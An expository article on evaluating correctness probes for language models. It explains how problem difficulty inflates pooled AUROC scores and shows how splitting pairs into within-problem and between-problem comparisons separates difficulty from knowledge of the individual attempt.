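# Question-only baselines and difficulty confounds in probe evaluation

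## Correctness probes and the rival explanation of difficulty

A correctness probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a language model and predicts whether the model's answer will be right. Researchers mostly train such probes on mathematics and logic, where a program can check the answer. Bulut (2026) reports in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that published probes of reasoning outcomes reach AUROC scores of roughly 0.79 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

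Those scores could mean that a model's internal state carries information about how its reasoning is going, but they could also reflect only how hard each problem is for the model. A probe that recognises hard problems will predict many failures correctly, even if it has no information about the particular run it scores. The usual way of evaluating probes does not distinguish such a probe from one that tracks the model's reasoning.

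### Hidden states, attempts and traces

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token position. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studies a 2.6-billion-parameter model in which each hidden state holds 2,048 numbers. Layers can draw on earlier positions in the text, so a hidden state well into the reasoning can still carry information about the problem stated at the start.

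An attempt is one run of the model on a problem, ending in a right or wrong answer. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so attempts at the same problem can differ. Researchers can also turn off the randomness, which is called greedy decoding and gives a single repeatable attempt.

A model's trace is the reasoning text it writes during an attempt. Traces can be long and often contain several provisional answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split each trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new line of reasoning. They used a second model to extract the provisional answer from each piece and mark it right or wrong, then stored the first model's hidden state at the piece's last token.

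### How researchers train a probe

The linear classifier probe dates from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced it as a way to study what the individual layers of a network do. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give a clean recipe for the correctness version. They had a model make one greedy attempt at each of 100 competition mathematics problems, compared every final answer with the reference answer, and kept the hidden state at the last token of each trace. The result is 100 rows of data, each with a vector *h* and a label, right or wrong. Logistic regression then looks for one weight per number in the vector (together, *w*) and a constant *b* such that

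$$p(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, with a penalty on large weights so that the probe does not simply fit the accidents of 100 rows. Yuan and colleagues did this at several layers, kept the layer that performed best in cross-validation, and tested the probe on 200 other problems. The language model itself stays as it was throughout. Some researchers use a small neural network in place of the weighted sum, as Zhang and colleagues did, though many of their probes turned out to be linear after tuning.

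High probe accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from the hidden states, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cautions that it is "less obvious" what one may infer from this success. Correctness probes are hard to interpret because they are trained only on the vectors and the labels. Any pattern in the vectors that correlates with the labels will reduce the training error, whether it describes the problem or the attempt to solve it.

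### AUROC by counting pairs

Suppose a probe gives six attempts the following scores, where a higher score means "more likely right".

| Attempt | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right |
| B | 0.7 | right |
| C | 0.4 | right |
| D | 0.7 | wrong |
| E | 0.3 | wrong |
| F | 0.2 | wrong |

The AUROC calculation pairs each right attempt with each wrong one, which makes nine pairs. A pair counts for 1 point if the right attempt has the higher score, half a point if the scores tie, and 0 if the right attempt has the lower score. Attempt A scores higher than all three wrong attempts, which gives 3 points. B ties with D and scores higher than E and F, which gives 2.5. C scores lower than D but higher than E and F, which gives 2. The total is 7.5 out of 9, so the AUROC is 0.83.

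AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible cut-off. The number can be understood without the curve. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains to radiologists that the area equals the chance of ranking a random pair correctly. In its worked example, one reader rated 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale. Pairing each normal scan with each abnormal one gives 2,958 pairs, and the reader scored 2,642 points out of a possible 2,958, or 0.893.

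AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is useful when nearly all attempts end the same way. Kirin's model answers about 95% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K correctly. A probe that always predicted success there would be 95% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair would be tied.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide for medical researchers, notes that AUROC also varies with the mix of cases. In a probe study, the cases are attempts at many different problems, and researchers normally pool them all to compute one AUROC. Most pairs then compare a right attempt at one problem with a wrong attempt at another, and every pair does if the study has only one attempt per problem.

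### The teacher who never watches the pupil

Kirin illustrates the rival account with a teacher who has seen the exam paper but never looked at the pupils. She predicts wrong answers on the hard problems and right answers on the easy ones, and she is often correct. Anyone who checked only her record might conclude that she is good at telling when a pupil is struggling.

"Hard" here has to mean hard for the model in question. The working measure is the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that are correct. A problem's pass rate may not match its textbook difficulty level, and it may differ between models. Bulut classified 89 mathematics problems by whether and how each of two small open models came to solve them, and the two models' classifications matched for only 42 problems. A pass rate from a handful of attempts is also noisy. If a model solves a problem half the time,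 it still has a 31% chance of getting at least three of four attempts right.

A confound is a third factor related to both the predictor and the outcome, so it can produce a link between them on its own. Difficulty fits this description. It affects whether the answer is right, and it is also reflected in the hidden states, because those states depend on the text of the problem. Bulut cites two earlier papers in which researchers decoded difficulty directly from hidden states.

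How far could difficulty alone take a probe? The problem set in David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, allows a rough calculation. David took 750 easy and 750 hard problems from the MATH benchmark, using its own difficulty levels and leaving out the middle one. The model, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones in one greedy attempt each. Now replace the probe with a label that says only "easy" or "hard", and count pairs:

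- In about 59.5% of pairs the right attempt is at an easy problem and the wrong one at a hard problem, so the label ranks them correctly.
- In about 35.5% both attempts carry the same label, and the pair counts half.
- In the remaining 5% the label ranks them the wrong way round.

That comes to an AUROC of about 0.77 from a single yes-or-no fact about the problem. David's probe, which read hidden states after four tokens of reasoning, reached 0.84. The calculation shows that 0.5 is the wrong baseline for that score, but it does not prove that the probe relied on the same fact. The probe also separated right from wrong answers within each of the two groups, though each group still spans a range of difficulties, so difficulty could explain that result too.

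### When the difference matters

A difficulty detector is the right tool for some purposes. For example, a company that runs a cheap model and an expensive one may want to send hard problems to the expensive one. It can make that decision from the problem alone, before the cheap model starts its attempt. It can decide how many attempts a model should make in the same way.

A score that reflects only difficulty can't help choose among several answers to one problem, because all the candidates share the same difficulty and so get the same score. Yuan and colleagues tried this kind of selection with their probe. On the 3-billion-parameter model where the probe had reached an AUROC of 0.95, taking the best-scored of twelve attempts gave the right answer 62% of the time, against 56% for a random pick and 75% for a simple majority vote. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe did slightly worse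 than random, 70% against 72%. At least one of the twelve attempts was right for about nine problems in ten, so there was room for better selection. The high pooled AUROC did not lead to good selection. Difficulty may not be the whole reason, since on a small set of problems the same team found that wrong attempts got higher error scores than right attempts at the same problem.

Stopping a bad attempt early also requires information about the attempt itself. A pure difficulty score stays the same throughout an attempt, so it contains no information about when the attempt went wrong, and a fresh attempt at the same problem would get the same score. David suggests using early probes to decide when to re-run a solution or pass it to a human reviewer. Difficulty may be reason enough to call in a reviewer, but it gives no reason to prefer a second attempt to the first.

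Monitoring a model's reasoning has the same requirement. A monitor that detects only difficulty will flag sound reasoning about hard problems and miss errors on easy ones. Catching these errors is arguably where a monitor is most useful, because nobody expects them.

Zhang and colleagues used their probe to end the reasoning once a provisional answer scored high enough, which cut generated tokens by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy. Such savings are only limited evidence that a probe detects correctness, because a method can also save tokens by generating fewer on easy problems. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, did this with token-level certainty, a measure of how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are. They used certainty early in a response to decide how many responses to generate, and certainty near the end to weight the votes of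 the finished responses. Compared with a majority vote over 256 responses, the method used 82.4% fewer tokens and raised accuracy slightly, from 78.71% to 79.54%. The saving came from the early, problem-level signal, while the gain from weighting votes, which requires information about individual responses, varied from model to model.

### Splitting the data by problem

When a dataset contains several attempts per problem, shuffling all the attempts and holding out a fifth of them is a poor way to test a probe. Attempts at the same problem begin with the same text and tend to have similar hidden states. If seven attempts at a problem are in the training data and six of them are wrong, the probe can learn to associate similar hidden states with failure and use that to classify the eighth attempt in the test data. It has memorised how that problem usually turns out, which doesn't help it classify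 attempts at new problems.

Statisticians call this data leakage. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for science that relies on machine learning, recommends that when a medical dataset has many samples from one patient, all of them go on the same side of the split. Kapoor and Narayanan's survey, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), collected reports of errors affecting 329 papers across 17 fields and found leakage in every field.

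The remedy is a problem-grouped split, in which no problem contributes attempts to both the training and the test data. How much it changes the result varies a great deal:

- *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports a correctness probe whose AUROC rose from 0.730 to 0.904 once questions about the same scientist could fall on both sides. Another detector on the same questions moved only from 0.908 to 0.917.
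- In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), grouped and ungrouped splits agreed to within 0.003 on all five models.
- *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) covers probes for human preference, built from pairs of replies. One fell from 84.5% accuracy to about 60% when both rows from a pair had to stay together. Another had scored 21.75%, far below chance, because a test reply tended to inherit the opposite label of its partner in the training data.

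So a leak can also lower a score, and nobody can predict by how much. A quick check is to confirm that no problem appears in both the training and test sets. If problems share a template or subject, as the questions about scientists did, they should be grouped by that template or subject before the split.

A grouped split does not remove the difficulty confound. It stops the probe from using past results on a particular problem, but the probe can still use general signs of difficulty on problems it hasn't seen. Kirin, who splits by problem and verifies the split in code, found this on synthetic logic puzzles. On held-out puzzles, prompt length and the number of reasoning steps in the proof together gave an AUROC of 0.686 without hidden states, compared with 0.758 for the probe on hidden states.

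## Deciding what the probe is claimed to know

Kirin's puzzle probe did only somewhat better than two simple facts about each puzzle. That result is compatible with the claim that hidden states reflect how hard a puzzle is, but anyone who claims that they reflect mistakes in the reasoning needs to explain why the probe's advantage wasn't larger.

Probe studies make four different claims, often without saying which. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

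| Claim | What the score has to match | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is hard for anyone | Ratings based on many people or many models | The probe beats length, vocabulary and topic on new problems |
| The problem is hard for this model | This model's pass rate | The probe beats general ratings and predictors that use only the text |
| This attempt is going wrong | The outcome of one attempt | The probe ranks right attempts above wrong ones at the same problem |
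| The answer just stated is wrong | The correctness of that answer at that point in the trace | The probe ranks right answers above wrong ones at the same problem, including answers the model later changes |

"Anyone" is shorthand. In practice the ratings come from students who sat a competition, from annotators, or from the combined results of many models.

Difficulty is a confound when the claim is about an attempt or an answer, but when the claim is about the problem, difficulty is the target and a probe that turns out to detect it has succeeded.

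### Evidence about an attempt or an answer

Kirin's study reports evidence for different claims. Among attempts that had not yet stated an answer, a probe using only the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.683, and a baseline using six facts about the puzzle plus the model's token probabilities reached 0.681. These figures compare attempts at different puzzles and would be expected if the probe mostly reflected difficulty. Kirin then compared right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle. The probe reached 0.740 on 73 held-out pairs, with a 95% interval from 0.636 to 0.831. Only this result is direct evidence about whether the probe detects an attempt going wrong, and it comes from just 43 puzzles.

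A weaker method is to compare attempts at different problems of similar difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) sorted problems into four groups by how many of three other models had solved them, and compared right and wrong attempts only within a group. The model's stated confidence reached an average AUROC of 0.74, and the best score in the study was 0.79. Grouping removes much of the effect of general difficulty, but two problems in the same group can still differ in how hard they are for the model under test, so the comparison does not fully separate the attempt from the difficulty of the problem.

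A claim that a probe detects whether a stated answer is right needs labels for that answer, like those Zhang and colleagues collected, because an attempt can include a wrong answer and still end with the right one. A probe could also detect signs that an attempt is going badly, such as repeated changes of direction, without detecting whether the latest answer is right.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared an error-detecting probe with a judge, which is a model's estimate of the probability that a solution is right. The probe did better for all three models at each of the MATH benchmark's five difficulty levels, by between 0.021 and 0.188, so its lead does not come only from easy problems. However, the levels are the dataset's own annotations, and problems within a level vary in how hard they are for a given model. The paper therefore treats the result as descriptive.

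### Reading difficulty from hidden states

The evidence for the weakest claim is strong. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models to predict difficulty ratings. The ratings for problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) come from item response theory, a statistical method that uses records of which students solved which problems to place every problem on one scale. The researchers measured success with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the probe puts the problems in the same order as the ratings and 0 when its order is unrelated to them. The highest correlation for any model was 0.88 on the AMC problems and 0.81 on programming problems from Codeforces.

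The AMC result also holds in other languages. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, translated the problems into 20 languages and trained a separate probe on each of the 21 versions. They kept all 21 versions of a problem on the same side of the split. On four small models, probes averaged between 0.79 and 0.86 in the language they were trained on and between 0.75 and 0.79 in the other languages.

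The probes may be reading something simpler than difficulty. Civelli and colleagues found that features such as problem length and operator count correlated with the ratings at only 0.10 to 0.32, but a richer text baseline does far better. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a linear model on TF-IDF features, which represent a text by the words it contains and give rare words more weight. This model reached 0.72 to 0.74 on AMC problems, against 0.83 to 0.87 for probes on hidden states. Much of what people find hard about these problems is therefore visible in the vocabulary, and a probe can pick it up without access to the model's reasoning.

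In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find where the difficulty signal comes from. They trained a linear probe on human difficulty labels for mathematics problems, then looked for attention heads (the components that move information between token positions) whose output raised or lowered the probe's prediction. When they suppressed the "easy" heads in Qwen2.5-7B and amplified the "hard" ones, the average predicted difficulty of level-3 problems rose from 2.7 to 3.8.

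This first test is close to circular, because the team had chosen those heads for their effect on the same probe. A later check with separately trained probes gave mixed results. Pushing towards "easy" clearly lowered predicted difficulty in a distilled DeepSeek model. In Qwen2.5-7B it lowered the prediction by 0.135, while changing random heads lowered it by 0.370. The evidence that difficulty can be decoded is much stronger than the evidence for any particular mechanism.

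### Hard for people and hard for the model

Lugoloobi and Russell's data hint at a gap between what people find hard and what models find hard. On GSM8K, where the difficulty ratings combine many language models' results from a public leaderboard, the best probe reached only 0.58, compared with 0.88 on AMC. But the two datasets contain different problems, and the GSM8K ratings don't measure how often the probed model itself succeeds.

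In a cleaner comparison, Lugoloobi and colleagues used one set of AMC problems and trained probes on the same models to predict either the human rating or the model's own pass rate. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.87 for the human rating and between 0.40 and 0.64 for the pass rate.

Noise explains part of this gap. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, made only five attempts per problem, so its estimated pass rate, the probe's target, was imprecise. But the smaller Qwen models made 50 attempts per problem, and their probes still reached only 0.64.

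The pass-rate signal contains information that the human rating lacks. At every reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's predictions separated solved problems from failed ones better than the human ratings did. As the model reasoned longer, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the human ratings fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. A study that uses textbook levels to control for difficulty will therefore leave some model-specific difficulty uncontrolled.

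Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, aimed at model-specific difficulty from the start. They treat the hidden states produced during an attempt as a chain of steps and train a small two-layer network to estimate a value *V* for each one, meaning the expected quality of the final answer from that point on. The estimate for the state before the first answer token is

$$V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward of the finished answer}],$$

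if one leaves out the discount for later steps. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is simply the pass rate.

On three benchmarks that include images, the method separated easy from hard problems for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. A problem counted as easy only if the model solved it in all three test attempts. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time gets three out of three only about half the time, so this rule will label as hard many problems that the model usually solves.

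### Probes that run before the answer

A pre-generation probe reads the hidden state after the model has processed the problem and before it writes anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one of the simplest versions. They put questions from TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, to six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model gave one answer with the randomness turned off. The team then averaged the hidden states for problems the model got right and, separately, for those it got wrong. The probe is the direction from the wrong average to the right one:

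$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score means that the state lies towards the "right" side.

The main baseline was a classifier that uses a text embedding of the problem instead of the model's hidden states. The embedding is a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the problem's wording. The classifier learns from the same record of right and wrong answers as the probe. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models, with logistic regression as the text classifier. Both methods were trained only on TriviaQA.

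| Test problems | Probe on hidden states | Classifier on text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, and a more flexible one, built from decision trees, beat it for all six. So on familiar kinds of problem, predictions from the question's wording and the model's track record were at least as good as predictions from its hidden states.

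The probe's advantage appears on new kinds of problem. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the hidden states contain a signal about the model's own competence that the text embedding lacks. They may be right, but the probe is also a much simpler classifier than the one used on the text embeddings, so it is less able to learn quirks of the training set. An average-difference probe on the text embeddings would have separated the two explanations.

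The probe fails to transfer to GSM8K. It does well on simple arithmetic, so the trouble seems to lie with multi-step word problems rather than with numbers. The hidden states still seem to carry some relevant signal, because a direction trained on GSM8K itself classified yes-or-no on that dataset with an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the TriviaQA direction. The set-up may also matter, since the six models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues solved 69%.

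Among the birth-year problems that one 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had some of the highest probe scores. Any model is likely to know those dates, so the scores are consistent with the probe detecting questions that are easy for anyone as well as questions that are easy for this model. The probe also gave a high score to the problem about A. A. Milne, which the model then got wrong, answering 1892 instead of 1882. The probe scored the problem before the model answered, so it could not have detected that mistake.

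Lugoloobi and colleagues tested pre-generation probes on mathematics and code, with a separate probe for each model and dataset. The probes' AUROC was above 0.7 in most settings. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, it averaged 0.84 across three mathematics sets, compared with 0.64 for word counts and 0.61 for problem length. But for a general Qwen model of the same size, length scored 0.73 and the probe 0.68. For a distilled DeepSeek model on programming problems, word counts slightly outscored the probe, 0.83 to 0.81.

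Their most striking result is that the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as GPT-OSS-20B moved from its low to its high reasoning setting, while the model's accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. That average can mislead because it gives equal weight to MATH, GSM8K and a 2025 competition set called AIME. On the 5,000 MATH test problems, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.848 to 0.855. The steepest drop was on AIME, from 0.731 to 0.375, but AIME has only 30 problems and the model failed just two of them at the high setting, so one more or one fewer failure could change that AUROC greatly.

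The AMC set provides better evidence for a decline, since the AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691 on its 2,975 test problems. The MATH result shows that long attempts are not always harder to predict from their starting point, though it makes sense that they could be, because more can happen along the way.

### Two meanings of "question-only"

The subtitle of *No Answer Needed* calls its method a "question-only" probe, which reads the model's hidden states. A question-only baseline, by contrast, is typically a control that makes predictions from the problem's text, using features such as its length, topic or embedding, and that a probe has to outperform. A reader who confuses the two could mistake a probe's success for the success of its control.

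The shared name makes some sense because the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same for every attempt at a given problem, as long as the prompt doesn't change. A pre-generation probe therefore meets Bulut's definition of a question-only predictor, one whose score depends only on the problem and the model. Researchers can also use that hidden state as a demanding baseline for probes that read the trace. It is safest to state whether the predictor reads text or hidden states each time the term appears.

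### Sending problems to different models

For routing, which means choosing a model for each problem, a difficulty signal is enough. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options: two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three reasoning settings. For a problem *x*, their router picks the option *i* with the highest value of

$$\hat{p}_i(x) - \lambda \hat{c}_i,$$

where *p̂* is the probe's estimate of the chance of success, *ĉ* is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets how much cost matters. With *λ* at zero, the router ignores cost and picks whichever option looks most likely to succeed.

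GPT-OSS-20B at its high setting solved 92.0% of the MATH problems for $40.00. The router solved 92.1% for $12.56, about 70% less. But using the medium setting for every problem would have solved 91.4% for $11.78, so most of the saving came from avoiding the high setting, which added little accuracy.

With less weight on cost, the router solved 92.8% of the MATH problems for $20.46, which is more accurate than any fixed choice and about half the price of the most accurate one. Routing had no benefit on GSM8K because one of the small models was already as accurate as the expensive setting. A router with perfect forecasts would have solved 95.7% of the MATH problems for $6.44, so better forecasts could still raise accuracy and greatly reduce the cost.

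Zhu and colleagues use their difficulty estimate in a related way, giving easy problems a single attempt and saving repeated sampling for hard ones. In both cases, the right test is whether the system gets more correct answers than a simple fixed policy for the same money.

### Does this count as self-knowledge?

A pass rate depends on both the model and the problem. Researchers disagree about whether a probe's success at predicting the pass rate from the model's hidden states shows that the model knows its own limits.

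Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that a probe's success at predicting hallucinations usually doesn't show that the model is aware of what it knows. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can score well by recognising history questions. The weakness is specific to the model, but the probe learned about it from the labels, and recognising a history question takes only reading comprehension. The question's format can also help the probe predict whether the model will be right, because a model that guesses on a two-option question will be right half the time.

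Seo and colleagues propose estimating how well a predictor does from information about the question alone, subtracting that from its full performance, and counting the remainder as self-awareness. This assumes that the contributions of question information and self-awareness add up. Where they overlap, the subtraction assigns the shared part to the question, so the method tends to give low estimates of self-awareness.

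The opposing case starts from the idea that private information should be hard to get from outside. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained some probes to predict a model's success from its own hidden states, and others to predict that same model's success from a different model's hidden states. If a model has privileged access to its own chances of success, the probes trained on its own states should predict better.

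On the full test sets, probes on a model's own hidden states mostly predicted its success no better than probes on another model's. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of the problems, so a signal that predicts one model's success will usually predict the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore retested the same probes only on problems where one model succeeded and the other failed. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5%, which appeared in all nine combinations of models and datasets. On mathematics there was still no advantage.

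The factual result is evidence of something model-specific, but its size is hard to interpret. A probe on another model's states may rely partly on signs that the other model will succeed. On these problems, those signs predict the wrong outcome, so the probe looks worse than it would on ordinary problems.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that some of their models answered "I don't know" without being told they could. Probe scores were lowest on the problems where this happened, lower than on those the model tried and got wrong. This is a different kind of support because it links the probe's signal to the model's behavior, which an outsider's record of the model's past performance would not explain by itself. Still, it is a correlation, and some questions may look obscure to any reader.

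There is a modest case for self-knowledge in factual recall, but the most direct test so far found none in mathematics, the subject of most correctness probes, at least in models of this size. A study that claims only to predict a model's pass rate doesn't need to establish whether the model has self-knowledge, but one that claims the model knows its own limits should run the same test on another model's hidden states and report the results separately for the problems on which the two models differ.

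## Why a pooled AUROC cannot separate difficulty from knowledge of the attempt

To show that a probe detects an attempt going wrong, a study needs to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Very few of the comparisons in a pooled AUROC are of this kind, and none are if the study has only one attempt per problem. This follows from how AUROC counts pairs, so it holds for every probe and every model.

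### Splitting the pairs

Suppose a study collects *R* right attempts and *W* wrong ones across all its problems. Pairing each right attempt with each wrong one gives *N* = *R* × *W* pairs. In *S* of these pairs both attempts are at the same problem, and in the other *D* they are at different problems.

If the probe earns *s* points on the same-problem pairs and *d* points on the different-problem pairs, with ties worth half a point as before, then

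$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{s + d}{N} = \frac{S}{N}\cdot\frac{s}{S} + \frac{D}{N}\cdot\frac{d}{D}.$$

The last step only multiplies and divides each part by its number of pairs, but it turns the parts into AUROCs of their own. The fraction *s*/*S* is the within-problem AUROC, the chance that a right attempt outscores a wrong one at the same problem. The fraction *d*/*D* is the between-problem AUROC, the same chance for attempts at different problems. Writing λ for *S*/*N*, the share of pairs that come from the same problem, gives the equation that Bulut uses:

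$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

The equation is exact for any score if the within-problem AUROC weights every same-problem pair equally. With other ways of averaging over problems, it holds only approximately. A study that pools attempts by several models should also treat each model-problem combination as a separate unit, as Bulut does.

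### Scores that stay the same within a problem

Some scores depend only on the problem, such as its length, a teacher's guess, the output of a pre-generation probe or even the exact pass rate. Such a score is the same for every attempt at a given problem, so every same-problem pair is a tie and counts as half a point. The within-problem AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, however well the score measures difficulty.

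Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a model makes ten attempts at each of two problems. It gets nine right on the easy problem and one right on the hard one. The score is 1 for every attempt at the easy problem and 0 for every attempt at the hard one. They report an AUROC of 0.9 for all twenty attempts together and 0.5 for each problem separately. Both values can be calculated by counting pairs of right and wrong attempts.

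| Right attempt at | Wrong attempt at | Pairs | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy problem | hard problem | 9 × 9 = 81 | won | 81 |
| easy problem | easy problem | 9 × 1 = 9 | tied | 4.5 |
| hard problem | hard problem | 1 × 9 = 9 | tied | 4.5 |
| hard problem | easy problem | 1 × 1 = 1 | lost | 0 |

The score gets 90 points from 100 pairs, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. In 18 of the pairs, both attempts are at the same problem, so λ is 0.18. The within-problem AUROC is 0.5 and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.988, so the equation gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. Of the 90 points, 81 come from comparing an attempt at the easy problem with an attempt at the hard one.

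*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives a similar example for systems that weight each answer's vote by its confidence. If the confidence is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one, all the answers to a question carry the same weight, and the result is an ordinary majority vote.

The same pattern appears in real data on agents, which are models that carry out a task over several turns. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) calculates a "difficulty oracle" from past results on each task, using no information from the run it scores. In one setting the oracle has a pooled AUROC of 0.9454 and a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5. Predictors that use information from the run have much higher pooled AUROCs than within-task AUROCs, which are only 0.517 after two turns and 0.543 after five.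 Pooled AUROC alone would rank the oracle as the best detector of failing runs, even though it can't distinguish between runs of the same task.

The exact value of 0.5 is also useful for testing the evaluation code. If a question-only baseline has a within-problem AUROC of 0.53, the code is letting its score vary between attempts at the same problem. An ungrouped split could cause this, because differently trained versions of the baseline may then score different attempts at the same problem.

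The leave-one-out pass rate is an exception because it varies within a problem. If five of ten attempts are right, each right attempt has four right attempts among the other nine and scores 4/9, while each wrong attempt has five and scores 5/9. Every wrong attempt therefore outranks every right one, and the within-problem AUROC is 0. Bulut points out that this happens only because each attempt is excluded from its own score, so a probe's within-problem AUROC should still be compared with 0.5.

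### How few pairs share a problem

λ is unusually large when there are only two problems. In a study with 100 problems and ten attempts at each, five of them right, each problem gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a right and a wrong attempt, or 2,500 same-problem pairs in all. The 500 right and 500 wrong attempts together make 250,000 pairs, so λ is 0.01, and 99% of the pooled AUROC comes from comparisons between different problems.

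The general rule takes only a little more algebra. Suppose a study makes the same number of attempts, *k*, at each of *n* problems, and the share of right attempts at problem *i* is *pᵢ*. That problem has *kpᵢ* right attempts and *k*(1 − *pᵢ*) wrong ones, so it contributes *k*²*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) same-problem pairs. Adding these up and dividing by the total number of pairs gives

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{n^2\,\bar p(1-\bar p)} = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}\right),$$

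where *p̄* is the average pass rate and Var(*p*) is the variance of the pass rates. The number of attempts per problem cancels out. λ can be at most 1/*n*, and it reaches that value only when all the problems have the same pass rate. The more the problems differ in difficulty, the smaller λ becomes, since problems that a model almost always solves or almost always fails contribute few mixed pairs.

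Making more attempts per problem therefore doesn't fix the pooled AUROC. A hundred attempts at each of the 100 problems would still leave λ at 0.01 or less. The extra attempts help only if the researchers compute the within-problem AUROC separately, because they can then estimate it from many more pairs.

When λ is small, even a large change in the within-problem AUROC has almost no direct effect on the pooled AUROC. In the 100-problem study, replacing a probe that is at chance within problems with one that ranks every same-problem pair correctly would raise the pooled AUROC by 0.005, if the different-problem pairs were left unchanged. Ordinary sampling error is much larger. In one of Bulut's analyses, with eight attempts at each of 128 problems, λ is no more than 1/128, or about 0.008, by the formula. The pooled AUROC of a hidden-state probe in that analysis was 0.849, with a 95% interval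 from 0.735 to 0.919.

A reader also cannot calculate the within-problem AUROC from a published pooled AUROC alone. The calculation requires the between-problem AUROC too, and it divides by λ, which magnifies any error. If λ is 0.01, rounding the pooled AUROC to three decimal places can change the result by up to 0.05.

With one attempt per problem, there are no same-problem pairs, so λ is 0 and the within-problem AUROC is undefined. David's study of early hidden states had this design. A pooled AUROC from such a study measures only how well the probe ranks attempts at different problems. Bulut concludes that even a high pooled AUROC cannot by itself show that the probe has information about the attempt. The remaining option is to build an explicit question-only baseline and test whether hidden states improve on it.

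### The same split in medical statistics

Bulut's equation applies an idea that medical statisticians had already developed for patients grouped by hospital. They use the concordance index, or C-index, which equals AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome. Patients correspond to attempts and hospitals to problems.

Van Oirbeek and Lesaffre (2010), in *An application of Harrell's C-index to PH frailty models*, split an overall C-index for grouped survival data into a within-group part and a between-group part. In *Assessing the predictive ability of a multilevel binary regression model* (2012), they extended the approach to yes-or-no outcomes, which is the case that matters for correctness probes. The R package documentation *Concordance measures in shared frailty and Cox proportional hazard models*, following work by Mauguen and colleagues, describes the overall measure as a weighted average of the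 within-group and between-group measures. *Bayesian criterion‐based assessments of recurrent event models* gives a similar formula in which the weights are the shares of comparable pairs, although its groups are types of event.

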